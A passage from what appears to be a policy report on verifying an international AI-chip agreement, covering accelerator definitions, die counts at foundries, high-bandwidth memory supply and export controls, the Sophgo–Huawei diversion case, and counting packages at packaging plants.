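| Google Ironwood TPU | Yes | Not published | Yes | 37,000 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | No, desktop computers | 184 billion | No | Below 4,800 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | No, gaming | 92 billion | No | 6,700 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Yes, along with graphics | 92 billion | No | 8,000 |
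| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | 4 trillion | No | Roughly 200,000 |
| Groq's first-generation chip | Yes | 27 billion | No | 6,000 |

Transistor count is a poor way to tell AI accelerators from other chips. A 30-billion limit would catch Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop processor with nearly as many transistors as a B300, and miss Groq's chip. Under the US rule, Apple can clear the M3 Ultra with a datasheet because it is an approved designer. Groq's chip is a harder case because BIS considers a package below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, yet this one has a TPP above 4,800 and would legally belong in 3A090.a. The foundry could not tell that from the transistor count.

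Inspectors who counted only HBM packages would correctly include the B300 and the TPU and exclude the Apple and gaming chips, but they would miss the other three accelerators. The Groq and Cerebras chips keep data in memory built into the logic silicon, and Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR, the cheaper memory common on graphics cards.

TPP correctly classifies six of the seven and misclassifies only the RTX 5090, a gaming GPU fast enough to exceed the limit. US rules deal with this through license exceptions for powerful chips not meant for data centers. But the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition contain the same die, so an inspector at the foundry couldn't tell which product a given die would go into. Nvidia differentiates them later by how much of the die it switches on, how much memory it adds and how it sells the card. Some buyers also use gaming cards for AI, so an agreement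 might count the die in both products.

Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single piece of silicon that takes up most of a wafer, so there are no ordinary dies to cut out and join to HBM. A count of CoWoS packages would miss it, but it would be very hard to overlook at the foundry. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS, which includes the gain from skipping zeros. The table assumes a dense speed of only a tenth of that, which still gives a TPP more than 40 times the US limit.

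Accelerators without HBM could also become more common. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, whose chips don't use HBM, and the HBM shortage gives designers a reason to look for alternatives to it. An agreement that applied only to chips with HBM would strengthen that incentive.

The markers probably work best in sequence. A foundry could start with process and die area, then declare any large die and its intended product. The packaging plant would record the number of dies and the type of memory, and inspectors would use measured TPP to settle doubtful cases. HBM would be a quick way to recognize the great majority of accelerators, but a chip shouldn't be exempt just because it lacks HBM. Small chips below the limits would still need attention if a customer ordered them in very large numbers.

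### Revising the definition

Any fixed limit on transistor count will catch more ordinary chips as they improve. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, already had 19 billion transistors. The US plans to raise its limit for chips without HBM to allow for this, but only by a third, to 40 billion in 2029. Apple's largest desktop processor grew faster, from 114 billion transistors in 2022 to 184 billion in 2025.

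Accelerators change too, sometimes in ways that distort TPP. The B300's 4-bit speed raises its TPP by half but doesn't help with work that needs 8 bits. Like H100-equivalents, TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips, so a later design that improved mostly in those areas would score barely higher.

BIS has had to change its rules repeatedly. It set the first performance limits in October 2022 and revised them a year later, after learning that chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well. The transistor rule followed in January 2025 and the narrower exemptions in November 2026. Ansari criticizes the European Union's AI Act for a similar problem. The Act sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training a model, while the computing power used in frontier training has doubled about every six months. It lets officials update the threshold but gives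 no formula for doing so.

An international agreement would need a regular schedule for revising its definition of an AI accelerator, and probably a faster procedure for unexpected designs. Governments might disagree about a change that affected one country's chips more than another's, so it would help to agree on the procedure in advance. Inspectors should also record the process, die area, transistor count, memory and speed of every advanced chip model, including those that fall outside the current definition. If the definition later changed, they would need these records to reclassify past production, keep a consistent count, and work out how many newly covered chips already existed.

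## Counting dies at the foundry

An accelerator's processor first exists as a physical object at the foundry, where the manufacturer already tracks it closely. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one mistake can ruin a batch worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the manufacturer has to know where every wafer is and what has happened to it. Inspectors would mostly need copies of records that engineers use every day.

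### The records a foundry keeps

When a plant puts a blank wafer onto the line, it logs a "wafer start". Wafers travel in lots of up to 25, in sealed carriers that robots move from machine to machine. Each wafer has its own serial number, and the plant's software logs which machines each lot went through and when.

Every chip design has its own mask set, and a scanner has to load the right mask for each layer, so its log records which design it printed on which wafers. Anyone trying to pass off accelerators as phone chips would have to falsify this log as well as the order.

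Technicians save the results of die testing as a test map, a grid of passes and failures. Some customers buy untested wafers and hire an OSAT to test them, so the OSAT would have to hand over those maps. Shipping records show how many wafers or dies left the plant and where they went, often to a packaging company rather than the customer.

An inspector would probably start with the mask sets. The foundry would declare which ones belong to accelerators, and the inspector would find every lot that went through a scanner with those masks, subtract any scrapped wafers and add up the passing dies on the test maps. The result should balance:

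good dies made = dies shipped + good dies destroyed + increase in stock

If it doesn't, either someone has made a mistake or dies have gone missing.

### From wafers to good dies

Analysts outside the foundry can't see the test maps, so they usually work backward from sales:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

"Units" here are finished accelerators with one logic die each. For a two-die package such as the B300, one would double the number of units before applying the formula. An inspector would use the formula in reverse to calculate how many accelerators a given number of wafers could supply.

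Nvidia's H100 has a die of 814 square millimeters. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 86 such dies if none of it went to waste. But rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and the saw needs a gap between dies, so the real number is about 60. For 10,000 wafers:

10,000 × 60 × 50% = 300,000 good dies

10,000 × 60 × 85% = 510,000 good dies

If 95% of packages survive assembly, the same number of wafers produces either 285,000 or 484,500 accelerators. Both yields are within the normal range for an advanced process. A count based only on wafer starts could therefore be wrong by a large fraction, and a dishonest foundry could easily hide dies by understating its yield. Reporting a yield of 60% when the true figure was 70% would hide 60,000 good dies for every 10,000 wafers.

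The count should therefore be based on tested dies, with wafer starts as a check. Wafer starts set an upper limit on the count, since 10,000 wafers can't supply more than 600,000 of these dies. They also show whether any test maps are missing and give inspectors a few months' warning of a rise in output.

Even a test map needs interpretation, because the designer decides what counts as a pass. The H100 uses at most 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die, so a die with several bad blocks can still become a normal H100. A worse one might go into a cheaper product. Inspectors should probably treat a die as usable until they see the plant destroy it, and retest a sample of the rejects. They could also compare the reported yield with yields for dies of similar size on the same process, since a foundry can't easily explain why one customer's chips fail much more often than everyone else's.

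### Which plants make accelerator dies

TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only leading-edge foundries outside China. Rapidus, in Japan, may soon join them. It has a pilot line and plans mass production in 2027. China's SMIC also makes accelerator dies, though on older equipment.

TSMC matters most by far. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists 14 wafer plants, but seven of them use smaller wafers and several of the others have little to do with accelerators. Judging by the processes at each site, the likely picture in late 2026 is:

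| TSMC plant | Main advanced processes | Accelerator work |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | 5- and 3-nanometer families | Most accelerator dies, including the B300's |
| First Arizona plant, Phoenix | 4-nanometer | Some dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu, and Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 2-nanometer | Dies for AMD's newest accelerators |
| Fab 15B, Taichung | 7- and 6-nanometer | Older designs and supporting dies |

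That makes five sites, one of which, Fab 18, is a campus of several large buildings. The list will get longer. TSMC expects its second Arizona plant to reach volume production in the second half of 2027, has started building a third, and has bought more land nearby. It also plans to make 3-nanometer chips at a second plant in Kumamoto, Japan.

### Finding accelerators among phone chips

Five sites are manageable, but most of what they make has nothing to do with AI, which is a harder problem. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 300-millimeter wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for the four big American designers works out to about 380,000 wafers, or 2.5% of that total. This is about 15,000 lots of 25 wafers a year, or roughly 40 lots a day.

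Forty lots a day is not many to follow, but inspectors would also need some assurance that the other lots were not accelerators. Those lots belong to companies with no part in the agreement. TSMC says its 3-nanometer process serves both smartphones and high-performance computing, and it has developed a version for cars. An inspector with full access to Fab 18 and its records could learn about the next iPhone's processor long before Apple announced it. TSMC also has its own secrets to protect, and its employees registered more than 656,000 of them in an internal system between 2013 and 2025.

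Most of the count doesn't require sensitive information. For an ordinary lot, an inspector might need only a code number, the die area and the number of wafers. The foundry could keep the customer's name and the circuit layout to itself unless something looked wrong. A computer inside the plant could also check the full records and release only the totals, if both sides trusted its software.

A camera at the end of the line could also tell a wafer of H100s, which has 60 or so large rectangles, from a wafer of 100-square-millimeter phone processors, which has around 600 small ones. The camera would reveal little about either design. This doesn't work for every accelerator. AMD's MI300X spreads its computing over eight dies of a little over 100 square millimeters each, so its wafers would look much like wafers of phone processors.

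Inspectors would therefore have to examine some ordinary lots more closely. Suppose a plant has falsely labeled 10 lots out of 1,000. If inspectors pick 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false label. If they pick 200, the chance is nearly 90%. Ten lots of H100-sized dies at a 70% yield would contain 10,500 good dies, and inspectors relying on random checks alone would have to examine many lots to have a good chance of catching cheating on that scale. Random checks would work much better alongside the scanner logs, which inspectors could search for undeclared mask sets.

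### Inspections and instruments on the line

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of chip plants among ten ways to check that countries are keeping their promises. Inspectors would try to establish how many chips a plant makes and what kind. An EUV scanner would show that the plant could make advanced chips, and the floor area or the number of lithography machines would set an upper limit on its output. Inspectors could take samples partway through production or stay at the plant permanently.

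Limits of this kind would be useful at a small plant that claimed to make no accelerators, but they would be much too loose at Fab 18. AI accounted for only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so a plant with an average mix could double its accelerator output by making fewer phone chips, without adding machines or floor space. Permanent monitoring of Fab 18's records would be far more informative.

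Wasil and colleagues mention chemical weapons inspections as a precedent. Inspectors tour the site, agree on a plan, examine the equipment and then review the records. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections if a government suspects cheating. Short-notice inspections would be valuable at a foundry because a plant can't quickly clear its line. The wafers on it have been there for weeks or months, and each has a history in several logs.

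The nuclear precedent is closer to a production count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nearly every country has to declare how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check these accounts with their own measurements, compare the building's layout with the declared plans, and watch the site with surveillance equipment. Each of these checks has a counterpart in a foundry. Inspectors could test a sample of dies themselves, look for an undeclared exit from the clean room, and install readers that record every wafer carrier entering a scanner or leaving the line. To under-report, the foundry would then have to fool the instruments as well as alter its books.

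TSMC would worry about anything that might slow or contaminate its line, so it would accept a passive reader at the door much more readily than a sensor inside a machine. The instruments would also have to be tamper-resistant, and customers would want to know exactly what data they collected. Baker found the same concerns in nuclear negotiations, where governments managed to get effective inspections, even at nuclear weapon bases, while protecting commercial secrets and limiting disruption. But those governments were all getting something in return, whereas Apple would carry much of the risk of a leak from a foundry and gain nothing obvious from an agreement on AI chips.

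Nuclear inspections have an encouraging record at declared sites. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type. An earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. Wasil and colleagues likewise name hidden manufacturing capacity, which no instrument at Fab 18 can detect, as the way to evade plant inspections.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system whose gaps governments can close quickly later. Foundries could start by regularly reporting wafer starts and good dies for accelerators, which requires no new equipment. Readers and permanent inspectors could follow if governments came to distrust the reports.

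### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

All of this assumes that the foundry knows whose chips it is making. TSMC once did not know, which caused the best-known failure of export controls at a foundry.

The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products. According to a letter to the Commerce Department from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo was a front for Huawei. The dies went into Huawei's main AI accelerators, the Ascend 910B and 910C. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

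In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei accelerator. TSMC's own production records had not exposed the scheme. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says the company notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that month. TSMC stopped supplying the customer and began an internal investigation. In January 2025, the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and issued the foundry due diligence rule.

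Estimates of the number of dies vary. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that there were nearly 3 million matching chips and thought they had probably ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million.

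A rough yield calculation supports the higher figure. The House committee's letter values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which would buy 50,000 wafers at about $10,000 each, a common estimate for 7-nanometer wafers. The 910B's die is usually given as about 665 square millimeters, so around 80 fit on a wafer, for a total of 4 million. Getting 2.9 million working dies would require a yield of 73%, and getting 2 million would require 50%. TSMC had been making 7-nanometer chips in volume since 2018, so 73% seems more likely. This is only a weak check, because the committee took its $500 million figure from SemiAnalysis too.

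Either number is large compared with Huawei's accelerator shipments. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each. The two years' shipments would need a little over 2 million dies. TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of that, although some of the dies used came from SMIC. SemiAnalysis calls the stored dies a "Die Bank", and Huawei was still drawing on it long after TSMC had stopped deliveries.

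In April 2025, sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in such transactions. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee still called the penalty "potential" and added that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

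TSMC says its role as a contract manufacturer "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). That is true, but it doesn't fully excuse the company. A relatively small designer was buying enough large dies for more than a million accelerators, and TSMC could have asked where the designer was selling them.

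The case shows that a foundry can count its dies exactly and still get the customer wrong. If TSMC had been reporting to inspectors under an international agreement, its total would probably have been right, but it would have listed the dies under Sophgo. If Sophgo had also lied about what the chips were for, the dies might have been left out of the accelerator count altogether. Inspectors should therefore follow the dies to the packaging plant and ask the customer to account for them. Buying accelerators on the open market and taking them apart would also help, since that is how TechInsights found these dies.

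The risk didn't end with Sophgo. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, warned that a gap in American rules might again let foundries supply unvetted intermediaries. The Republican chairman of the House committee raised a similar concern in August, though he believed TSMC and other foundries were still following the due diligence rule. When the US tightened that rule in November, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026). The pause threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, so doubts about some customers can also hurt legitimate ones.

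### Samsung and Intel

An agreement that covered only TSMC would count most accelerator dies today, but it would give designers a reason to use other foundries. Samsung has advanced plants in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea, and in Taylor, Texas. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla at the Taylor plant. Several of China's AI chip companies were still relying on Samsung and TSMC before the November rule, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona and is looking for outside customers.

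Moving a chip design from TSMC to Samsung usually takes a year or more, because each foundry has its own design rules and engineers have to rework the layout and order a new set of masks. The delay gives inspectors some warning. The conversion from wafers to dies would also change, because the same design can have a very different yield at another foundry.

Inspectors can also compare TSMC's records with its customers', because TSMC doesn't sell chips under its own name and every die it makes has an outside buyer. Intel and Samsung both design their own chips. If either made an accelerator for itself, the same company would place the order, print the wafers and receive the dies, so inspectors would have no independent purchase record to check at this stage. They would have to rely more on the scanner logs and their own instruments.

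## Counting high-bandwidth memory

A B300 needs eight stacks of HBM, which a packaging plant sets beside the foundry's logic dies. Most HBM goes into accelerators, so a large shipment is strong evidence that someone is about to build them, though it is harder to work out how many.

### How a stack is built

HBM is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The memory maker prints DRAM dies on its own wafers, then etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between the stacked dies. The maker then grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper and tests the dies to find the good ones.

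At the bottom of each stack is a base die, a logic chip that manages traffic between the memory and the accelerator. Machines bond the memory dies on top of it, usually eight or twelve of them, seal the gaps and cut the stacks apart. Then the maker tests each stack. Small losses add up, because one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve bonds works 99% of the time:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

About one stack in nine would then fail, although spare connections let makers repair some of them.

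Wafers are a poor unit to count here, just as they are at the foundry. If a wafer holds about 500 memory dies and between 50% and 70% of them end up in working twelve-die stacks, each wafer supplies about 21 to 29 stacks.

Base dies are better to count, since each stack has exactly one. Memory makers produced their own base dies for HBM3E, the generation in the B300. For HBM4, the next generation, SK Hynix buys them from TSMC, so inspectors could use TSMC's records to check SK Hynix's output independently. Samsung uses its own foundry, and *Weekly news roundup* (Li, 2026) cites an analyst who says that HBM4 base dies have filled its 4-nanometer lines. A count of base dies would still not show how many memory dies sit on each one or how many stacks fail.

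The best place to count is final test, where each stack is complete and the maker knows its type. The industry standard for HBM already provides for an electronic identity that includes the manufacturer, date, capacity and serial number. Inspectors could collect the serial numbers at the memory plant and later read them from a sample of finished accelerators. A stack whose serial number was not on the inspectors' list would point to undeclared production.

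### Who makes it, and where

| Company | Main sites for HBM wafers | Main sites for stacking and test | Share of HBM revenue, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Icheon and Cheongju | 50% |
| Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Cheonan and Onyang, South Korea | 33% |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan | Taichung, with a Singapore plant to follow | 18% |

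The shares are estimates by the research firm Counterpoint, which Jie (2026) reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. They add up to 101% because of rounding. HBM's concentration index, calculated from these shares, is 3,913 rather than 4,174, so the market is slightly less concentrated than the higher figure suggests. Inspectors who counted only finished stacks would have to watch about half a dozen sites, most of them in South Korea.

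The ranking is changing quickly. SK Hynix had 64% of revenue a year earlier, while Samsung rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter. The investment firm Bernstein thinks Samsung then overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). An agreement that monitored only the market leader would have had to switch companies within months.

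Capacity is harder to determine. Micron could process 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and planned to add up to 60,000 more by the end of 2026 (권, 2026, *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*). At 21 to 29 stacks a wafer, 100,000 wafers would supply 2.1 to 2.9 million stacks a month, enough for 260,000 to 365,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Samsung and SK Hynix both have more capacity than Micron.

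Forecasts are even less reliable. SK Hynix plans to spend about $710 billion at three South Korean sites over the coming decades and has brought its Yongin project forward by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). But Bank of America expected the company to add only about a sixth of its planned memory capacity by 2028, according to TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026).

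### From gigabytes to accelerators

An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 carries 288, so the same amount of HBM can equip 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. The table shows how many chips a million gigabytes could equip for each of four Nvidia models. The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to meet American export limits on sales to China.

| Accelerator | HBM per chip | Chips per million gigabytes | Their computing power in H100-equivalents |
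|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3,500 | 8,700 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 10,400 | 1,600 |

Memory tracks computing power better than it tracks the number of chips, at least for the H100 and the B300. The H100 has 1.4 times as much computing power per gigabyte as the B300. The H20 is an exception because Nvidia cut its processing speed but kept plenty of memory. A limit measured in gigabytes would also encourage designers to put less memory on each chip.

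The designer couldn't simply move stacks between these models. An H100 uses five 16-gigabyte stacks of an older generation, while a B300 uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM3E. Inspectors should therefore record the number of stacks of each type and the buyer of each batch. They would also need a list of how many stacks each accelerator model uses. Then:

accelerators = stacks used × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

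Suppose a designer receives 10 million stacks, puts 400,000 into storage and uses the rest for B300s. If 95% of packages survive:

9,600,000 × 0.95 ÷ 8 = 1,140,000 accelerators

The same memory would supply 1,520,000 accelerators of a six-stack model. A designer that sells both kinds could hide some of its output by misreporting the mix, so inspectors would need to confirm it at the packaging plant.

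### What outsiders can see

Memory makers report their revenue every quarter, but they don't consistently separate HBM from other DRAM, so Epoch AI had to estimate the size of the HBM market. It multiplied SK Hynix's DRAM revenue by the share the company said came from HBM, which was 40% in the last quarter of 2024. It then divided the result by SK Hynix's estimated share of the HBM market to get a world total.

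This works only while the shares are up to date. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue was $55.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Applying the old 40% share would give about $22 billion of HBM revenue, nearly three times Bernstein's estimate. Ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that HBM's share of revenue fell even as HBM sales grew. Worldwide HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in computers and servers, rose by 500% (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026).

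Revenue can also rise without much growth in shipments. TrendForce estimates that total DRAM revenue grew 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that units shipped grew about 4%. The two firms' figures may not match exactly, but most of the increase clearly came from higher prices.

Converting dollars into accelerators makes the uncertainty much worse. A billion dollars buys enough HBM for about 230,000 B300s at $15 a gigabyte, or for a little over a million H100s at $12. An inspector who knew only that a company had spent $1 billion on HBM could misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of more than four.

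Contracts would be more useful. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). With so few large buyers, inspectors could ask for each contract and compare the promised quantities with actual deliveries. Those quantities aren't public, and the agreements can also cover ordinary DRAM. TrendForce says such contracts cap prices for about half of all DRAM purchases, so two customers may pay different prices for the same product.

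Trade data can show when and where memory moves. Bernstein based its estimates on South Korean export figures, which are broken down by region. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so the regional totals roughly separate the two companies' exports. Exports from SK Hynix's regions almost doubled between August and September 2026.

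Bernstein also divided the value of exports by their weight. Samsung's figure was about four times SK Hynix's in September, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung was selling more of the newest memory. The gap doesn't mean that Samsung's prices were four times as high. According to the export figures, 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia. Malaysia's large chip-packaging industry may explain this. But Malaysia is also one of five countries for which BIS introduced license requirements on advanced chips in November because of the risk of diversion. The export totals don't identify the buyers, so an agreement would need the underlying shipping records.

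### The export controls and the rush to beat them

The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, and companies had until December 31 to comply. The main test is memory bandwidth density, which is the speed at which a stack moves data divided by its area. The controls apply above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM2E, two generations older than the B300's memory, moves about 460 gigabytes a second and measures roughly 11 by 11 millimeters:

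460 ÷ 121 ≈ 3.8

That is nearly twice the limit, and newer stacks exceed it by much more. The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States could apply the limit to South Korean companies because it also expanded a rule on foreign goods that depend on American technology.

Chinese firms bought HBM in the remaining weeks. Epoch AI calculates that the 7 million stacks Samsung reportedly sent to China that December would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion if each held 16 gigabytes. A shipment of that size is plausible, since about $2.65 billion of HBM went to buyers other than the four big American designers that quarter. Some of that remainder would have gone to other American companies, and some may be model error.

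Each of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips uses four stacks, so 7 million stacks would equip 1.75 million chips. Huawei is thought to have obtained roughly 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Those dies would need 11.6 million stacks, so one month's purchases could have covered about 60% of the total. Other Chinese companies may have bought some of the memory, and Huawei presumably already had some in stock.

Such a hoard would be very hard to find. Each stack is less than a millimeter thick, and without trays and packing, the silicon in 7 million of them would take up only about 0.6 cubic meters. Inspectors would do better to reconstruct past sales from the three makers' records than to search warehouses. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS's slow rulemaking can alert buyers to coming controls and give them time to stockpile. Negotiations over an international agreement would probably take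 longer and be harder to keep quiet, so governments should ask memory makers to preserve their sales records before talks begin.

The controls also have a gap, because they exempt HBM already packaged with a processor. The exemption exists because other rules cover advanced processors, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some HBM was reaching China attached to cheap logic chips with weak solder, so that the buyer could remove it. A count should therefore follow each stack until it is in a recognized accelerator, not just until it is packaged.

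China has pressed the United States to relax its HBM controls, and some experts consider HBM a key obstacle to China's production of Ascend chips. The controls appear to remain in force, since the summary of BIS's November 2026 rule includes no change for HBM.

### Memory in ordinary storage

Companies with nothing to hide also hold unpackaged HBM. Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's raw materials imply that the company had $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM waiting to be packaged in January 2026. The midpoint of the assumptions gives about $1.4 billion, which at $15 a gigabyte is enough memory for about 330,000 B300s.

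AMD's stock of raw materials grew from roughly $350 million to $909 million during 2025, while its stock of unfinished products grew by only 11%. This suggests that AMD was buying parts well ahead of production. Google and Amazon are harder to judge because their outside partners handle manufacturing and packaging. Epoch AI doesn't model their inventories, and thinks it underestimates how much HBM they use as a result.

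These stocks could easily look like missing memory, so memory makers, designers and packaging plants should each declare the stacks they own or hold on the first day, with serial numbers where possible. Afterward they would report only additions and withdrawals. Ownership and location both matter because a designer's memory may be stored at another company's packaging plant.

### Switching between kinds of memory

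HBM shares most of its production steps with ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker can convert existing lines. It needs extra equipment to make the vertical connections, bond the dies and test the stacks, but not a new building full of lithography machines. In November 2026, SK Hynix was discussing orders for HBM4 bonding, cutting and inspection equipment that it wanted in full operation in the first half of 2027, according to *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). Counterpoint expects most of the major new memory plants to start production only in 2028. A DRAM plant that makes no HBM today could therefore start making it long before a new plant opens, and equipment orders may be the earliest warning.

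Makers can also switch capacity from HBM to ordinary memory. TrendForce said in June 2026 that SK Hynix had moved some HBM capacity to ordinary server and mobile memory after problems delayed customers' approval of its HBM4. Current prices give makers a reason to switch. Counterpoint's average DRAM price of $1.90 a gigabit is about $15 a gigabyte, and Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard DDR5 memory. Unless HBM sells for roughly three times as much per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary memory may earn more. Memory makers might therefore resist a limit on HBM less than accelerator designers would, though that could change when DRAM prices fall.

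Base dies are also becoming more varied. Some designers want custom versions with their own circuits, which foundries would make. This would help inspectors, because a custom stack is useful mainly to the customer that ordered it. But designers could also move some work from the main processor into the base die, and a record of memory capacity alone wouldn't show the change.

Designers can also avoid HBM. After the US restricted the H20, Nvidia planned a chip for China called the B30 with GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. A GDDR7 chip is much slower than a stack of HBM. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR7, moves less than 2 terabytes a second, against 8 for the B300, which uses HBM. The lower bandwidth is a serious handicap for training large models and running them quickly, but buyers can partly compensate with more chips. GDDR7 also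 goes into large numbers of gaming cards, so inspectors would learn far less about AI from counting it than from counting HBM.

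## Counting finished packages at advanced packaging plants

Packaging plants join logic dies and HBM stacks into packages, each of which is one accelerator. Inspectors can count these packages directly. Before this step, they have to calculate the number of accelerators from part counts, using yields and parts lists that a dishonest company could misstate.

### How the parts become one unit

TSMC's CoWoS process starts with a wafer of interposers. In CoWoS-S, each interposer is a single piece of silicon with vertical connections through it. In CoWoS-L, each interposer contains silicon bridges surrounded mostly by resin and metal wiring.

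A machine places tested logic dies face down on the interposers, which are still part of one wafer, and sets the HBM stacks beside them. Thousands of tiny solder bumps connect each die to the wiring below. The plant fills the gaps with resin, adds larger solder bumps to the underside and saws the wafer apart. Each piece now holds the logic and memory for one accelerator.

Another machine mounts the piece on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that spaces the connections widely enough to attach to a server board. The package then goes to final testing.

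More than one company may handle the same package. SPIL, a Taiwanese subsidiary of ASE, mounts some of TSMC's sawn pieces on substrates, and specialist test companies check many finished chips. If TSMC and SPIL both reported "packages", the same accelerator could be counted twice. An agreement should therefore specify one event to count. Mounting on the substrate is a good choice because it happens once per accelerator and comes before the test that sorts good units from bad.

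### Giving each package a serial number

The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss needs a unique identifier for each chip. The packaging plant is the natural place to create the entry, because before packaging the parts might still go into different products, and afterward the accelerator may already be on its way to another country.

Manufacturers already mark packages with codes for quality control. Someone could copy a printed code or grind it off, so inspectors should also read an electronic identity from the logic dies, if the designer has built one in. The entry for a B300 would list both logic dies and all eight HBM stacks under one package number, so inspectors could later check it against the foundry's and memory makers' records.

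Scher and Thiergart propose documents that follow components along the supply chain, along with cameras, inspectors and inventory audits at chip plants. In a packaging plant, the audit would check a simple balance:

packages mounted = packages passed + packages failed + increase in packages awaiting test

After the count, inspectors could seal the shipping cartons. Wasil and colleagues point to the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear materials as a precedent.

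High yields make the balance hard to cheat. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98% of packages survive. A foundry, by contrast, may lose 15% to 50% of its dies. If a plant mounts 100,000 packages and reports that 95% work when 98% do, it hides 3,000 accelerators but has to account for 5,000 failures. Inspectors could ask to see all 5,000 failed packages and watch the plant crush them. A foundry that understated its die yield by ten percentage points would be much harder to catch, because the reported figure would not be surprising.

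These are good reasons to count accelerators mainly at advanced packaging plants. Also, most of the plants' output is for AI, and inspectors there need much less confidential information to recognize an accelerator than they would at a foundry.

The main weakness is that inspectors at a packaging plant can count only the chips that reach it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at fabrication, which would cover dies diverted before packaging. Some accelerators also skip this kind of packaging. Cerebras builds its processor from a whole wafer, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, describes an agreement for Cerebras to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of capacity through 2028. That is enough electricity for several hundred thousand B300s, so inspectors would need to count wafer-scale chips separately.

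### Why packaging wafers are a poor unit

Companies and analysts usually measure CoWoS in wafers per month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* converts accelerators into packaging wafers like this:

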